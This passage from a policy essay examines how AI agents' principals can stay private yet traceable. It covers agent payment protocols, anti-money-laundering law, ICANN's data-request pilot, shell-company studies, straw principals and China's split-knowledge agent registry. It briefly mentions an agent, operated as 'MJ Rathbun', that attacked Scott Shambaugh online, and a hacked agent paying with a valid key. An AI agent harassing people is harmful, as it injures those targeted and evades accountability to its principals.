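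Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a registered agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests so that a merchant can tell it from an unapproved bot. The agent can also pass on details that help the merchant recognise a returning customer. Merchants want this for loyalty schemes and fraud checks, but Alice doesn't want to be recognised. Even with a token, the merchant learns who she is if the agent fills in her name and home address on the next page.

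The x402 protocol, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, requires the least information about the payer. A website answers the agent's request with a price, and the agent replies with a signed authorisation to move that amount, usually in a *stablecoin*, a digital token designed to keep a steady value, such as one dollar. The authorisation contains the sending and receiving blockchain addresses, the amount, a time limit and a random number, but no name. But the seller can look up the sending address and see every other payment made from it. Alice could use a new address for each seller, but she would have to fund each one, and those transfers could link the addresses.

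Hawkins (2026) observes in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* that existing agent payment protocols verify a person's consent, an operator's identity or possession of a key, but not which program is running. A hacked agent with a valid key can therefore still pay. His draft would tie permission to spend to one approved program and have secure hardware prove that this program controls the key.

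The draft also offers a way to enforce Alice's €5,000 limit, which her agent could exceed by ordering from two sellers who didn't know about each other. Hawkins requires a single company to carry out all payments under a total limit, because several companies would each allow the full amount. A payment provider is better placed to do this than Mesa because it already sees the payments. The provider needs to know how much the agent has spent, but it doesn't have to tell the sellers who Alice is.

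### Paying from a private wallet

If Alice and a seller both hold stablecoins in wallets that only they control, she can pay the seller without any provider passing on her name. The EU regulation exempts crypto transfers between two people when no provider is involved.

Many sellers will prefer to receive the money in an account at an exchange. An EU exchange that receives crypto from a private wallet must obtain the sender's name and other details, which under the regulation come "usually from its client", in this case the seller. So although Alice would have avoided naming herself to an exchange, the seller's exchange would ask the seller who she is. Some stablecoin payments may be exempt, because the EU's exemption for card purchases also covers similar digital devices used only to pay for goods and services, but it is unclear whether an agent's wallet qualifies.

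Hale Price would be more useful here than in the case Hardjono and Pentland describe. The seller could forward the attestation to its exchange, and the firm could send Alice's details to the exchange without showing them to the seller. Alice would have to consent in advance, and the firm would have to reply before the exchange released the money. This might be reasonable for a €4,000 licence, but it would be far too much trouble for most agent payments if they resemble those in a study Hawkins cites, which found a median agent payment volume of $0.70.

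American rules for stablecoins are still being written. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that an April 2026 proposal would explicitly apply the Travel Rule to transfers of regulated payment stablecoins. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that a second proposal would require issuers to identify only their direct customers, because the agencies thought it unfeasible to check every holder. Somebody who received the coins from a friend could therefore remain unknown to the issuer. In October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished rules on reserves and redemption for the issuers it oversees. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) notes that the agency left money laundering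 and sanctions to a separate rulemaking.

### The EU's ban on anonymous crypto accounts

From 10 July 2027, a new EU regulation will ban crypto providers from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that disguise transactions, for example by using coins designed to hide who paid whom. An exchange could not open an account for Alice's agent based only on a blinded attestation, because it would not know whose account it was. The exchange could let the agent use a pseudonym with sellers if it had identified Alice itself.

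Financial institutions may sometimes rely on an identity check by another regulated business, such as a law firm. But a blinded attestation from that business isn't enough, because FATF's standards require the institution to obtain the customer's identity immediately. Only the copies of supporting documents can wait until the institution asks for them.

The ban does not apply to software that lets people hold their own crypto, so Alice could keep her private wallet. This may change, since the EU regulation on transfers required the European Commission to assess by July 2026 whether private wallets needed further restrictions.

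### The law firm's own duties

FATF's standards require lawyers to identify their clients and report suspicious transactions when they do certain kinds of work, such as managing client money, buying property or setting up companies. EU law is similar. Comparing and filing two attestations is not obviously among these kinds of work. But if Alice pays a bill through the firm's client account or leaves a deposit there, the firm is managing her money. In the EU, the firm would then have to check who she is and could not simply take Mesa's word for it.

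A European firm that suspects money laundering must generally report it, unless it learned the facts while advising a client on their legal position or representing them in court. It usually cannot warn the client about the report. Mesa's members may therefore not be told of every disclosure, even if the membership agreement promises notice.

Hale Price is in Arizona, and the main American law against money laundering does not automatically treat lawyers as financial institutions. The firm must still obey sanctions and report cash receipts above $10,000. Since 2023, the American Bar Association has also told lawyers in its model rules to assess the facts of each representation and refuse a client who wants help with a crime or fraud. A firm that automatically countersigns 500,000 attestations a month can't look into each one, so it would have to examine members when they join and watch for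 unusual requests afterwards.

If the firm regularly forwarded payments from members to sellers, it might also need to register as a money transmitter. American rules exempt a business that moves money only as a necessary part of some other service, but the firm would find it hard to claim this exemption if paying sellers became the service. It would be better for a licensed payment provider, which already has to know Alice's name, to hold her deposits.

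## What does the record of existing intermediaries show?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of countersigned blinded attestations, so there are no figures for how often a firm like Hale Price would answer a seller, how long it would take, or how many members would be fronts for somebody else. The best evidence comes from businesses that already stand between hidden customers and the people looking for them, such as domain-name registrars and firms that sell shell companies.

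### Hidden owners of domain names

Anyone who registers a domain name gives their contact details to a registrar, the company that sells the registration. Whois, a public directory, used to show these details, but registrars have hidden most of them since the GDPR took effect in 2018. Schnell's *New Data on Domain Name Contact Availability and Privacy* reports that nearly 90% of generic domain names, such as those ending in .com, now have no identifying contact information in the directory. The study was sponsored by Schnell's employer, Verisign, which runs .com.

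Some owners also use a privacy service or a proxy. Tucows (2025), a registrar, distinguishes the two. With a *privacy service*, the customer still owns the registration, but the directory shows the service's details. With a *proxy*, someone else registers the name and is liable for whatever happens on the site. A law firm might act as a proxy for a client who doesn't want competitors to notice an upcoming business launch.

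In the 2023 scheme, Hale Price resembles a privacy service, because it holds the member's name and passes on messages but doesn't owe the member's debts. Tucows typically identifies a customer of its own privacy service only in response to a subpoena or warrant. It tells other inquirers tox use the published details to contact the customer. So an ordinary commercial service already lets people contact a customer without learning the customer's name, at least when the customer chooses to reply.

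### ICANN's request service

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has tested a central system for requesting hidden registration data from registrars. ICANN (2026) reports that police, trademark owners and others submitted over 3,700 requests to this system, the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS), between November 2023 and November 2025. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. In the other 19%, they disclosed only part of the data or the data were already public.

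ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) lists the reasons registrars gave for refusals up to June 2025:

| Reason for refusal | Times given |
|---|---|
| The law does not allow disclosure | 651 |
| The request is incomplete, or the requester did not supply more information | 639 |
| Other | 401 |
| The requester must correct something else first | 287 |
| The request breaks the service's terms | 272 |
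| The domain has moved to another registrar | 23 |
| The data are already public | 1 |

These add up to 2,274 reasons for 1,865 refusals, so registrars must sometimes have given more than one. About 41% of the reasons were that the request was incomplete or needed some other correction. Requesters could presumably have fixed many of these problems, but the RDRS gives them no direct way to discuss a request with the registrar.

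Tucows has had better results outside the system. It dropped out of the pilot, according to Domain Incite, and handles requests itself. Tucows' *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)* reports that it disclosed data for 60% of the 116 requests it received from September to December 2025 and denied only 6%. It attributes this to requests improving after registrars published a list of the information a request must contain. The comparison is rough because the requesters and their requests differed, but Hale Price would do well to publish a similar list.

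Up to June 2025, approvals took 7.7 days on average and refusals 16.4. The monthly averages varied widely, with approvals taking 3.3 days in March 2025 and about 29 in June. A seller with an unpaid invoice could probably tolerate either wait, but someone being attacked online by an agent could not. In May 2026, ICANN introduced a 24-hour limit for urgent police requests, compared with up to 30 days for ordinary ones. *Cops get special Whois access rights* (Murphy, 2026) calls the new powers "toothless for now".

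Registrars also had trouble telling who was making a request. Some requesters wrongly described themselves as law enforcement, and the RDRS did not verify anyone's identity. Registrars downgraded 140 requests from expedited to standard and upgraded none. Hale Price would find it easier to check requests from sellers, because a seller can produce an order signed by the agent. A victim like Shambaugh, who never traded with the agent, might have no comparable evidence.

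When a domain uses a privacy or proxy service, someone who requests the owner's identity can receive only the service's details and then have to apply again elsewhere. ICANN does not require registrars to disclose the customer behind such a service. The countersigned scheme could have the same problem if Mesa, the data cooperative, admitted shell companies as members. Hale Price would open its archive and find the name of a company that might be hiding someone else. Mesa should therefore record who controls any company that joins.

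The pilot was also expensive. By June 2025, ICANN had spent about $2.9 million and received 3,264 requests, which works out to roughly $880 per request. Nearly all of the money went on building and running the system, and an extra request cost almost nothing. A law firm could use much simpler software, but it would still have to pay for staff and security even if few sellers complained.

Participation is voluntary, and by the end of the pilot, participating registrars managed only 46% of generic domains. In a letter titled *GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report* (2026), the chair of ICANN's board says the board declined to adopt 18 recommendations for a permanent system because it wants mandatory participation and clear rules for domains that use a registrar's affiliated privacy or proxy service. The RDRS will continue until November 2027. According to ICANN's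 *Notes and Action Items* (2026), a team has until February 2027 to deliver revised recommendations.

A registrar can weigh a requester's needs against its customer's privacy and disclose a name without a court order, whereas an American lawyer normally needs the client's consent. The 26% approval rate therefore doesn't predict how often Hale Price would approve requests. Without advance consent, it would probably grant a smaller share of informal requests, but it could grant nearly all well-documented requests about unpaid debts if clients had clearly consented to disclosure in those cases.

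A requester who is refused disclosure can at least complain to ICANN. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports 77 complaints about disclosure requests in seven months, of which 26 led to investigations of registrars. A seller could complain about Hale Price to the state bar, but the firm could usually answer that its duty of confidentiality required silence.

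### Asking for an untraceable company

An archive is useful only if the right name is in it. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often businesses that form companies check their customers' identities. International rules require these businesses to collect identity documents so that the authorities can trace a shell company (one with no real business of its own) to the people who control it.

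The researchers invented 21 consultants and emailed 3,773 providers in 182 countries in their names, making 7,466 approaches. Each consultant wanted a company, gave reasons such as tax and confidentiality, and asked what identity documents the provider needed. If a reply didn't mention documents, the researchers asked again. In 48% of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none. One provider had explained in an earlier exchange that it took no information and so could give none.

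These are shares of the replies, and many providers never answered. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so some providers might have asked for documents later. Even so, a customer who wanted an untraceable company could keep writing to providers until one offered it.

The researchers varied the emails at random to see what influenced providers. Telling them about the rules made them no more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money to avoid the rules made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

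*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the results of 2,161 of the project's requests with official assessments of each country's laws. A country's grade for its rules on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in what its providers did. A seller should therefore not assume that firms in a country with good laws keep good records.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a pool of over 6,000 providers. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) tentatively concludes that stricter rules had not improved compliance over the decade and that compliance may have declined.

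Mesa would face a similar temptation, since its members want privacy and would pay its costs. But a formation business can collect a few hundred dollars and never hear from the customer again, whereas Mesa would have a continuing relationship with each member and often several years of bank records. An auditor could check Mesa's admissions by sending in invented applicants. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested banks in a similar way in *Banking bad?*, forming shell companies and asking for accounts in the companies' names.

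### Undercover visits to lawyers

Lawyers have not done much better. In 2014, the campaign group Global Witness sent an investigator with a hidden camera to 13 New York law firms. He posed as an adviser to an African government minister who wanted to bring suspicious money into the United States without being linked to it. Global Witness reported in *Lowering the Bar* (2016) that lawyers at 12 of the firms suggested ways to do this, mostly through companies or trusts that would hide the minister's name.

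The meetings were preliminary, and none of the firms took the investigator on as a client. The sample was small and included only firms that had agreed to meet him, so it may have missed more cautious firms. It would be unfair to conclude that 12 out of 13 New York firms would launder money, but a law firm's countersignature is not evidence to a seller that the firm turns away suspicious clients.

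The lawyers in the test gave private advice, whereas Hale Price would sign statements for strangers to rely on, so it would have a reputation with sellers to protect.

### Registered agents and nominees

American states require a company to appoint a *registered agent*, a person or business in the state that receives legal papers for it. Once a claimant has delivered a lawsuit to the agent, the company has been served, even if the agent doesn't know who owns the company. Delaware requires companies to give their agents the name and telephone number of someone who can receive messages. If a company doesn't do this, the agent may resign.

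The registered agent is probably the best precedent for letting Hale Price accept a lawsuit for Alice, the buyer of the map data. It shows that service can work routinely without identification, and Delaware's rule about contact details would be worth copying. But a claimant who serves a registered agent is suing a company with a registered name and perhaps a bank account in that name. Alice is easier to pursue in one respect, because Hale Price has her name and a court can order the firm to disclose it, whereas a registered agent may not have the owner's name.

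A claimant who tries to find out who is behind the company may find a *nominee*, someone recorded as a director or owner who acts for another person. *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry* (2021), a study of the Netherlands, describes such people as directors only "on paper". It instructs researchers to look for them with Google, LinkedIn, maps and business databases. Providing nominee directors is legal in the Netherlands if the provider has registered with the Dutch central bank.

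A few nominees can front for thousands of companies. In 2012, the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 people who had together served as nominee directors of more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each. There seems to be no reliable count of how often claimants trace a company to a nominee and can get no further.

If a nominee keeps proper records, a court can order them to name the client. Mesa could make the client easier to trace by asking members to declare whether they are acting for anyone else and including the answer in the plain attestation. An honest professional nominee would have little reason to lie, but someone hired to conceal a fraudster would have reason to.

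### Straw principals

As He and colleagues point out, a trace can end at a definite legal person who is not the one responsible. Checking documents doesn't catch a straw principal paid or coerced to enrol, because the documents are genuine.

The US Justice Department prosecuted a close equivalent. Minh Vong, a Maryland man, obtained remote software jobs at 13 American companies between 2021 and 2024 and let people overseas, including a man in China, do the work. The companies paid more than $970,000 in salary. One of them had interviewed Vong by video and looked at his driving licence and passport. The check correctly identified Vong, but someone else would be writing the code.

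The blockchain security company CertiK reported in 2022 that it had found more than 20 online marketplaces where people offered to pass identity checks for somebody else, with prices starting at about $8 for opening an account. CertiK sells its own identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in making ordinary ones look weak. But its findings fit what is known about Idena, where people accepted payment for access to their verified accounts.

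Vong could probably have joined Mesa easily. He had a real passport, and a person in his position would have real bank statements showing a salary. Suppose he then authorised an agent that somebody else controlled, and the agent ran up the €4,000 map bill. The seller would have a good claim against him because he signed the mandate. But a person who rents out their name for $8 is unlikely to have €4,000, so a guarantee from Mesa would protect the seller better than a claim against that person.

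Someone like Shambaugh, who wanted an explanation rather than money, could ask a court to make the straw answer questions. But a straw recruited through an anonymous chat account may not know who was paying.

Mesa can make straws more expensive to use by limiting how many agents each member can authorise. Suppose a straw costs $100. Without a limit, an operator needs only one straw to run 1,000 agents. With a limit of 20 agents per member, the operator needs 50 straws, which cost $5,000, and has to keep all 50 quiet. The limit would deter spammers more than it would deter a fraudster who needs only one agent for one large theft.

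Mesa's bank records could also help it notice a straw after admission. A member who earns €1,500 a month but whose agents order €5,000 of data every week is either running a business or lending out their name, and Mesa could ask which before issuing another attestation. The blinded scheme normally hides what the agents buy, but Mesa could instead watch for unexplained payments into the member's account or sudden jumps in the spending limits the member requests. A member acting under threat may need help, so Mesa should question members by telephone or in person, in case the operator is reading their messages.

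## Who else could hold the identity, and how do the arrangements compare?

Hale Price, the law firm in the map-data example, can connect Alice's name to her agent by opening one file, and so can Mesa, her data cooperative. A thief or a dishonest employee therefore needs access to only one office. The Chinese registry that He and colleagues described in July 2026 avoids this by dividing the record between two government agencies.

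### Split-knowledge binding

China's police ministry runs a national service that verifies people's identities online. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, keeps the register of agents. The identity service knows who a person is but not which agents they run, while the SIC can tell which agents belong to the same person without knowing who that is. He et al. call this arrangement *split-knowledge binding*.

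Suppose Chen Yu, an invented shopkeeper in Chengdu, wants an agent to order stock without giving suppliers her name.

1. *Prove her identity.* The SIC's app sends her to the police service's app, which checks her identity and scans her face. The SIC receives only a confirmation and a reference number, say 7731. The police service gives every organisation a different number for her, so the SIC can't use 7731 to find her in anyone else's records.
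2. *Link the agent.* She installs a program from the SIC on her own computer. Her agent creates a key pair, and she registers its public key. The SIC files the key under 7731 and issues a credential confirming that a verified person is behind the agent. The credential contains neither her name nor the number.
3. *Prove the link at each call.* When the agent contacts a supplier that requires accountability, it generates a fresh proof from the credential. The supplier checks the proof and keeps it as evidence.
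4. *Trace.* If the agent defrauds the supplier, a legal authority orders the SIC to hand over the number for that agent. It then orders the police service to say whose number it is. Only the authority ever has both answers.

Companies prove their identity to a national register of organisations rather than to the police service. Linking an agent is voluntary, though suppliers can refuse agents without a credential.

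Revocation takes effect at the agent's next call. The SIC can also act against the reference number, which could cut off all of Chen Yu's agents without revealing her name. This is the power that He and colleagues call a "pseudonymous kill switch". Only authorised government agencies may request its use, but He and colleagues have not settled which agencies qualify or whether Chen Yu could appeal.

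Because the police hold the names and the SIC holds the records of agents, stealing one set of records doesn't on its own reveal who is behind an agent. But the SIC can see all of Chen Yu's agents together under 7731, and suppliers can pool what they know about any one agent because its public address never changes. Alice's agent avoids this by using a new key for each seller.

### Has the service launched?

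He and colleagues wrote that the system was built and running in internal tests, and would open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. No launch announcement or figures on agents or traces seem to have appeared by early December. They had promised to publish even unfavourable results, and not to treat a low number of traces as proof that the system deters misuse.

The police half was already in wide use. It gives people a code of letters and digits that contains no readable information about their identity, according to Wang (2025) in *New measure to ensure online safety*. By July 2026, 40 million people had enrolled and the service had carried out 280 million identity checks, according to an anniversary notice from the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau, *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (公安部网安局, 2026). These figures cover people who log in to apps and websites, not agents.

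China has several other agent-identity projects with similar names and aims. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, describes seven national standards for connecting agents, published in June as guidance. 王 and 夏 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, report for the state broadcaster that organisers have issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under these standards. Standards for auditing agents and for agent transactions are still to come, according to 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*.

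CAICT, a telecommunications research academy, is testing its own agent-identity network. *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), a report in the local newspaper 厦门日报, says a trial centre opened in Xiamen on 18 September, after one in Beijing. *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), an October report from IT168, says Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC, the national internet registry, have launched a platform that identifies agents by domain names and certificates. CNNIC also issues the agents' addresses in the split-knowledge system, so the platform and that system are easy to confuse. Neither report mentions dividing records between the police service and the SIC, so neither is evidence that the split-knowledge system is running.

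### The argument for attribution

He and his colleagues argue that a victim can get a legal remedy only if there is a reliable route from the agent's action to a definite legal person. They consider three other ways to hold agents accountable and find each insufficient. Monitoring everything an anonymous agent does can still leave a victim with nobody to sue. A bad reputation helps other suppliers avoid an agent but doesn't compensate a supplier it has already harmed. Restrictions on what agents can do prevent some harm, but victims still need a remedy for the rest. The argument covers only acts with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract.

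This is too strong for financial losses. If Mesa's guarantee fund pays the map seller, the seller has a remedy even though nobody has traced Alice. The seller still needs a legal person to claim against, but that can be a guarantor who did nothing wrong. The argument works better when only the principal can provide what the victim wants, as when Scott Shambaugh wanted to know why an agent had attacked him. Even then, the trace may lead to a straw principal.

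It is also unclear whether an unpaid supplier could get a trace in China. Breach of contract is among the harms that He and colleagues say require attribution. But their examples of *function creep*, the spread of a power beyond its original purpose, include an authority that starts with cases of serious crime and moves on to civil disputes. They don't say what kind of claim, or how large a loss, would justify a trace.

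### What the split cannot prevent

The separation between the agencies is institutional rather than cryptographic, so an authority that orders both to disclose their records can combine them. He and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese state can lawfully do this. The separation may be especially weak in a police investigation, because law enforcement is among the authorities that can request a trace and the police ministry already runs the service that holds the names.

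No single body can audit a complete trace. The SIC logs which number it disclosed, and the police service logs which number it looked up. An auditor would need both logs to check that the two requests belonged to the same lawful case, but could then also identify people. He and colleagues suggest three measures, none of which exists yet: an independent body with power to demand both logs, public statistics, and a periodic review of who may request traces.

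Neither agency would tell Chen Yu about a trace, because neither knows that a person has been identified. By contrast, an American lawyer who receives a subpoena has to try to notify the client. The Chinese design also excludes people who fail the face scan, and face recognition makes more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others.

Victims cannot unmask anyone themselves. He and colleagues accept this limit in order to keep names from businesses, since a dishonest supplier could misuse any means of unmasking available to an honest one. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the name, but not for preventing a victim from sending the principal a message. Hale Price can forward a letter the same day without revealing who Alice is. The paper by He and colleagues describes no similar service, although the SIC could presumably pass a complaint to the program on Chen Yu's computer.

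All four authors have ties to the system. The lead author runs a company that helped develop it and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and the others work for institutions involved in it. They are unusually frank about its weaknesses, but outsiders cannot inspect it to confirm that it works as they describe.

### Platforms and payment companies

In commercial systems, a company usually registers every agent and knows who is responsible for it. Products from Okta, Ping Identity and others tie each agent to a human sponsor and let the operator see what the agent does (He et al.). Otsuka and colleagues describe Vouched, which sells "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on the customer checks banks perform. They found that products of this kind use incompatible credentials, so a seller who accepts one may not be able to read another.

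A platform can act faster than a court. If GitHub had verified the person behind each agent, it could have shut down all of the MJ Rathbun operator's accounts within hours of a complaint, and perhaps barred the operator from opening more. A website in the Chinese system can block one agent, but the agent's owner can link another. The website would have to ask the authorities to block the owner.

The drawback for the principal is that the platform's operator knows her name and sees what her agent does. If Alice's agents used 50 platforms that each registered them, 50 companies would have her name, compared with two in the countersigned scheme. Chan and colleagues point out that many online services already identify their users, so an agent's actions there can be traced by default. But some services have only a pseudonym, and there is no comparable system for agents that deal with each other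 directly.

A payment company is a more natural choice for purchases, because it already has Alice's name and could pay the seller from her deposit after a dispute. But it wouldn't help Shambaugh, since the Rathbun agent didn't pay matplotlib for anything.

### Wallets that the user controls

With a digital identity wallet, Alice would hold her own credentials and decide what to show each seller. No firm would need an archive that connects her to her agents. The EU's wallets are the largest planned example, though Otsuka and colleagues note that these wallets are designed for citizens, not agents.

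According to He and colleagues, accountability faces three problems. Alice can choose to disclose nothing, her agent may make thousands of decisions that she cannot approve one by one, and nobody can identify her if she is unwilling or unavailable. A wallet lets an honest principal come forward easily, but the map seller needs help most when Alice doesn't want to come forward.

The signature on a European wallet credential doesn't change, so an issuer that saw the seller's copy might be able to recognise it and work out whose credential it was. EU law forbids issuers to obtain data that lets them track users' transactions without the users' authorisation, but He and colleagues point out that the technology doesn't enforce this. A seller can't count on tracing users this way, though, because the issuer may not have kept a record of its signatures and a later version of the wallet may fix the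 problem.

Alice could instead include an encrypted copy of her name that an outside party can decrypt. That would give the seller a way to find her, but somebody would again have to hold the key.

### Committees with shared keys

A committee could hold that key, with threshold cryptography ensuring that no member can use it alone. He and his colleagues concede that this protects against abuse better than their own design, because an official making an improper trace would need other members' keys as well as a signed order. They kept the institutional split because the police service already offered anonymous checks, and a threshold system would have meant rebuilding the national service.

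They also doubt that a national committee would be independent, since the state would probably appoint its members. Mesa would have more freedom to choose, and could pick a consumer group, a trade association for sellers, a retired judge and two law firms from different cities, and require any three to agree. The sellers' association would have reason to resist pressure from members, as the consumer group would from sellers.

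Such a committee would be hard to keep working for years. Its members would have to protect their keys, replace the keys when someone left, and answer requests promptly. A committee that meets once a month is too slow to help a victim of harassment and too expensive to use for a €300 bill.

### When the law firm fails

The law firm is easier to set up than a committee and can exercise judgement, which a wallet can't. But its archive contains everything needed to identify Alice, so its failures are more serious than those of an agency that holds half a record.

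*Theft.* If Hale Price countersigned 500,000 attestations a month and kept each for six years, a common time limit for suing over a written contract, it would hold 36 million. Whoever copied the archive could identify the principal behind every agent in it. Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies, lost 11.5 million documents in the 2016 Panama Papers leak. Hale Price could limit the damage by moving attestations to offline storage after they expire, since it needs old ones only when somebody complains.

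An employee who looks up one name and sells it is harder to notice than a hacker who copies millions of files. Hale Price could require two people to approve each lookup and have Mesa tell Alice whenever one happens. In the Chinese system, a corrupt employee at one agency would need an accomplice at the other.

*Collusion with the cooperative.* Mesa and Hale Price both know Alice's name, so their collusion mainly threatens the seller. They could issue an attestation for an invented person or both claim to have lost the file. The hash prevents them from later blaming Bob for Alice's order, but not from inventing a customer at the start. Since Mesa pays the firm, an outside auditor should occasionally pick attestations at random and check that the people exist. In China, collusion between the agencies would instead threaten the principal, because together they could identify her without a legal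 order.

Mossack Fonseca announced in 2018 that it was closing, partly because the leak had damaged its reputation. If Hale Price closed, the seller would lose its contact and perhaps the only address where it could serve Alice with legal papers. Mesa would still have the plain attestation, which the seller could check against the hash no matter who supplied it, but Mesa might not want to cooperate. The countersignature policy should therefore name a second firm that has agreed to take over the archive and answer inquiries, and Alice should authorise that firm in advance to accept legal papers for her.

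### Two firms in two countries

Mesa could also extend the 2023 scheme, in which one law firm keeps all the records, by splitting control of the archive between two firms. Hale Price would compare the plain and blinded attestations as before, encrypt the plain one with a Luxembourg firm's public key, and delete the readable copy. Hale Price would then have records it can't read, and the Luxembourg firm would have a key but no records. To identify Alice, Hale Price would send her encrypted attestation to the Luxembourg firm, which would decide whether to decrypt it.

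This would help against theft and insiders. If each firm has a 5% chance of a serious breach over ten years, and the breaches are independent, the chance that both are breached is 0.25%. The two firms should use different software and security contractors, because a flaw in a shared system could expose both. Being in different countries matters less for this purpose. A hacker who stayed inside Hale Price's system could still read new attestations before the firm encrypted them.

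Splitting the identity between two firms would make closure a greater risk, because both would be needed to recover a name. If each firm has a 90% chance of being able to answer when a claim arrives, the chance that both can is only 81%. With three firms, any two of which could recover a name, it would be about 97%, and the chance of breaches at two or more firms would be about 0.7%. Three firms would therefore be more likely than two to be able to recover a name, and much safer against breaches than one.

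The international split may not give Alice the intended protection from a single government while Mesa keeps a readable copy. An American court could order Mesa to produce that copy without involving either law firm. Even if Mesa had deleted its copy, the court might order Mesa, as the client, to tell the Luxembourg firm to open the record. American disclosure rules cover documents that a party controls, and courts often treat a client as controlling its lawyer's files.

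An honest seller would pay more to unmask Alice. If proceedings in a second country doubled the cost, the smallest claim worth pursuing would rise from the earlier rough estimate of €5,000 to about €10,000. Splitting the archive between two firms in the same country would avoid this cost and still give most of the protection against theft.

The Chinese design suggests a simpler split between Mesa and Hale Price. Mesa would verify Alice and give Hale Price only a reference number, and Alice would register her agents' keys directly with Hale Price. Neither company on its own could then connect her to an agent. But the seller would lose Hale Price's independent copy of her name and would depend on Mesa, which has a duty to put Alice's interests first.

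### Private power or state power?

| Holder | Who can connect the agent to the principal | What one theft could expose | How a counterparty gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | The firm or the cooperative | Names and agents together | A forwarded letter, then a court order |
| Two Chinese agencies | An authority that compels both | Names or agents, but not the link | A trace by a legal authority |
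| Platform or payment company | The company | Names, agents and their activity | A complaint to the company, or a court order |
| User-held wallet | The user, and perhaps the issuer | One user's credentials | The user's consent |
| Committee with shared keys | Enough members acting together | One share, useless alone | A decision by enough members |

He and colleagues propose choosing among such arrangements by asking whether private companies or the state pose the greater threat to the principal. They favour leaving the identity with the state if companies are the greater threat, because businesses then have no name to misuse. They favour letting users hold their own identity if the state is the greater threat. But if courts cannot restrain the authority that makes traces, they advise "do not deploy escrow here", however great the threat from companies.

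Alice mainly fears that sellers will profile her or that competitors will learn where she plans to build a wind farm. The law firm suits her because it keeps her name from sellers, while a court can still order disclosure if she cheats a seller. Registering with every platform would be the worst choice for her.

A journalist whose agent collects public records about corrupt officials has more to fear from the state. She should avoid both the Chinese registry and any law firm that her own government can compel. An anonymous credential that nobody can trace, with a deposit to cover any damage, would protect her much better. But anyone her agent falsely accused would have no way to find her, which is a serious drawback.

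Chinese reactions to the police identity service show that both threats can matter at once. The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* reports an official's claim that a pilot had cut the collection of user data by 89%, and social media users' suspicion that the service would make monitoring easier. The official and the users could both be right, because a person can reveal less to companies while becoming easier for the state to follow. He and colleagues do not say whether Chinese courts restrain the authorities enough for the researchers' own system to pass the test. Without evidence that the courts do, a journalist or activist should assume that it fails.

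He and colleagues also predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so agents will deal mostly within groups of countries that trust one another's courts. They note that no agreement yet exists for recognising agent identities across borders. A law firm has an advantage here because a foreign seller can already ask an American court to order an Arizona firm to disclose a name, though the process is slow and expensive.
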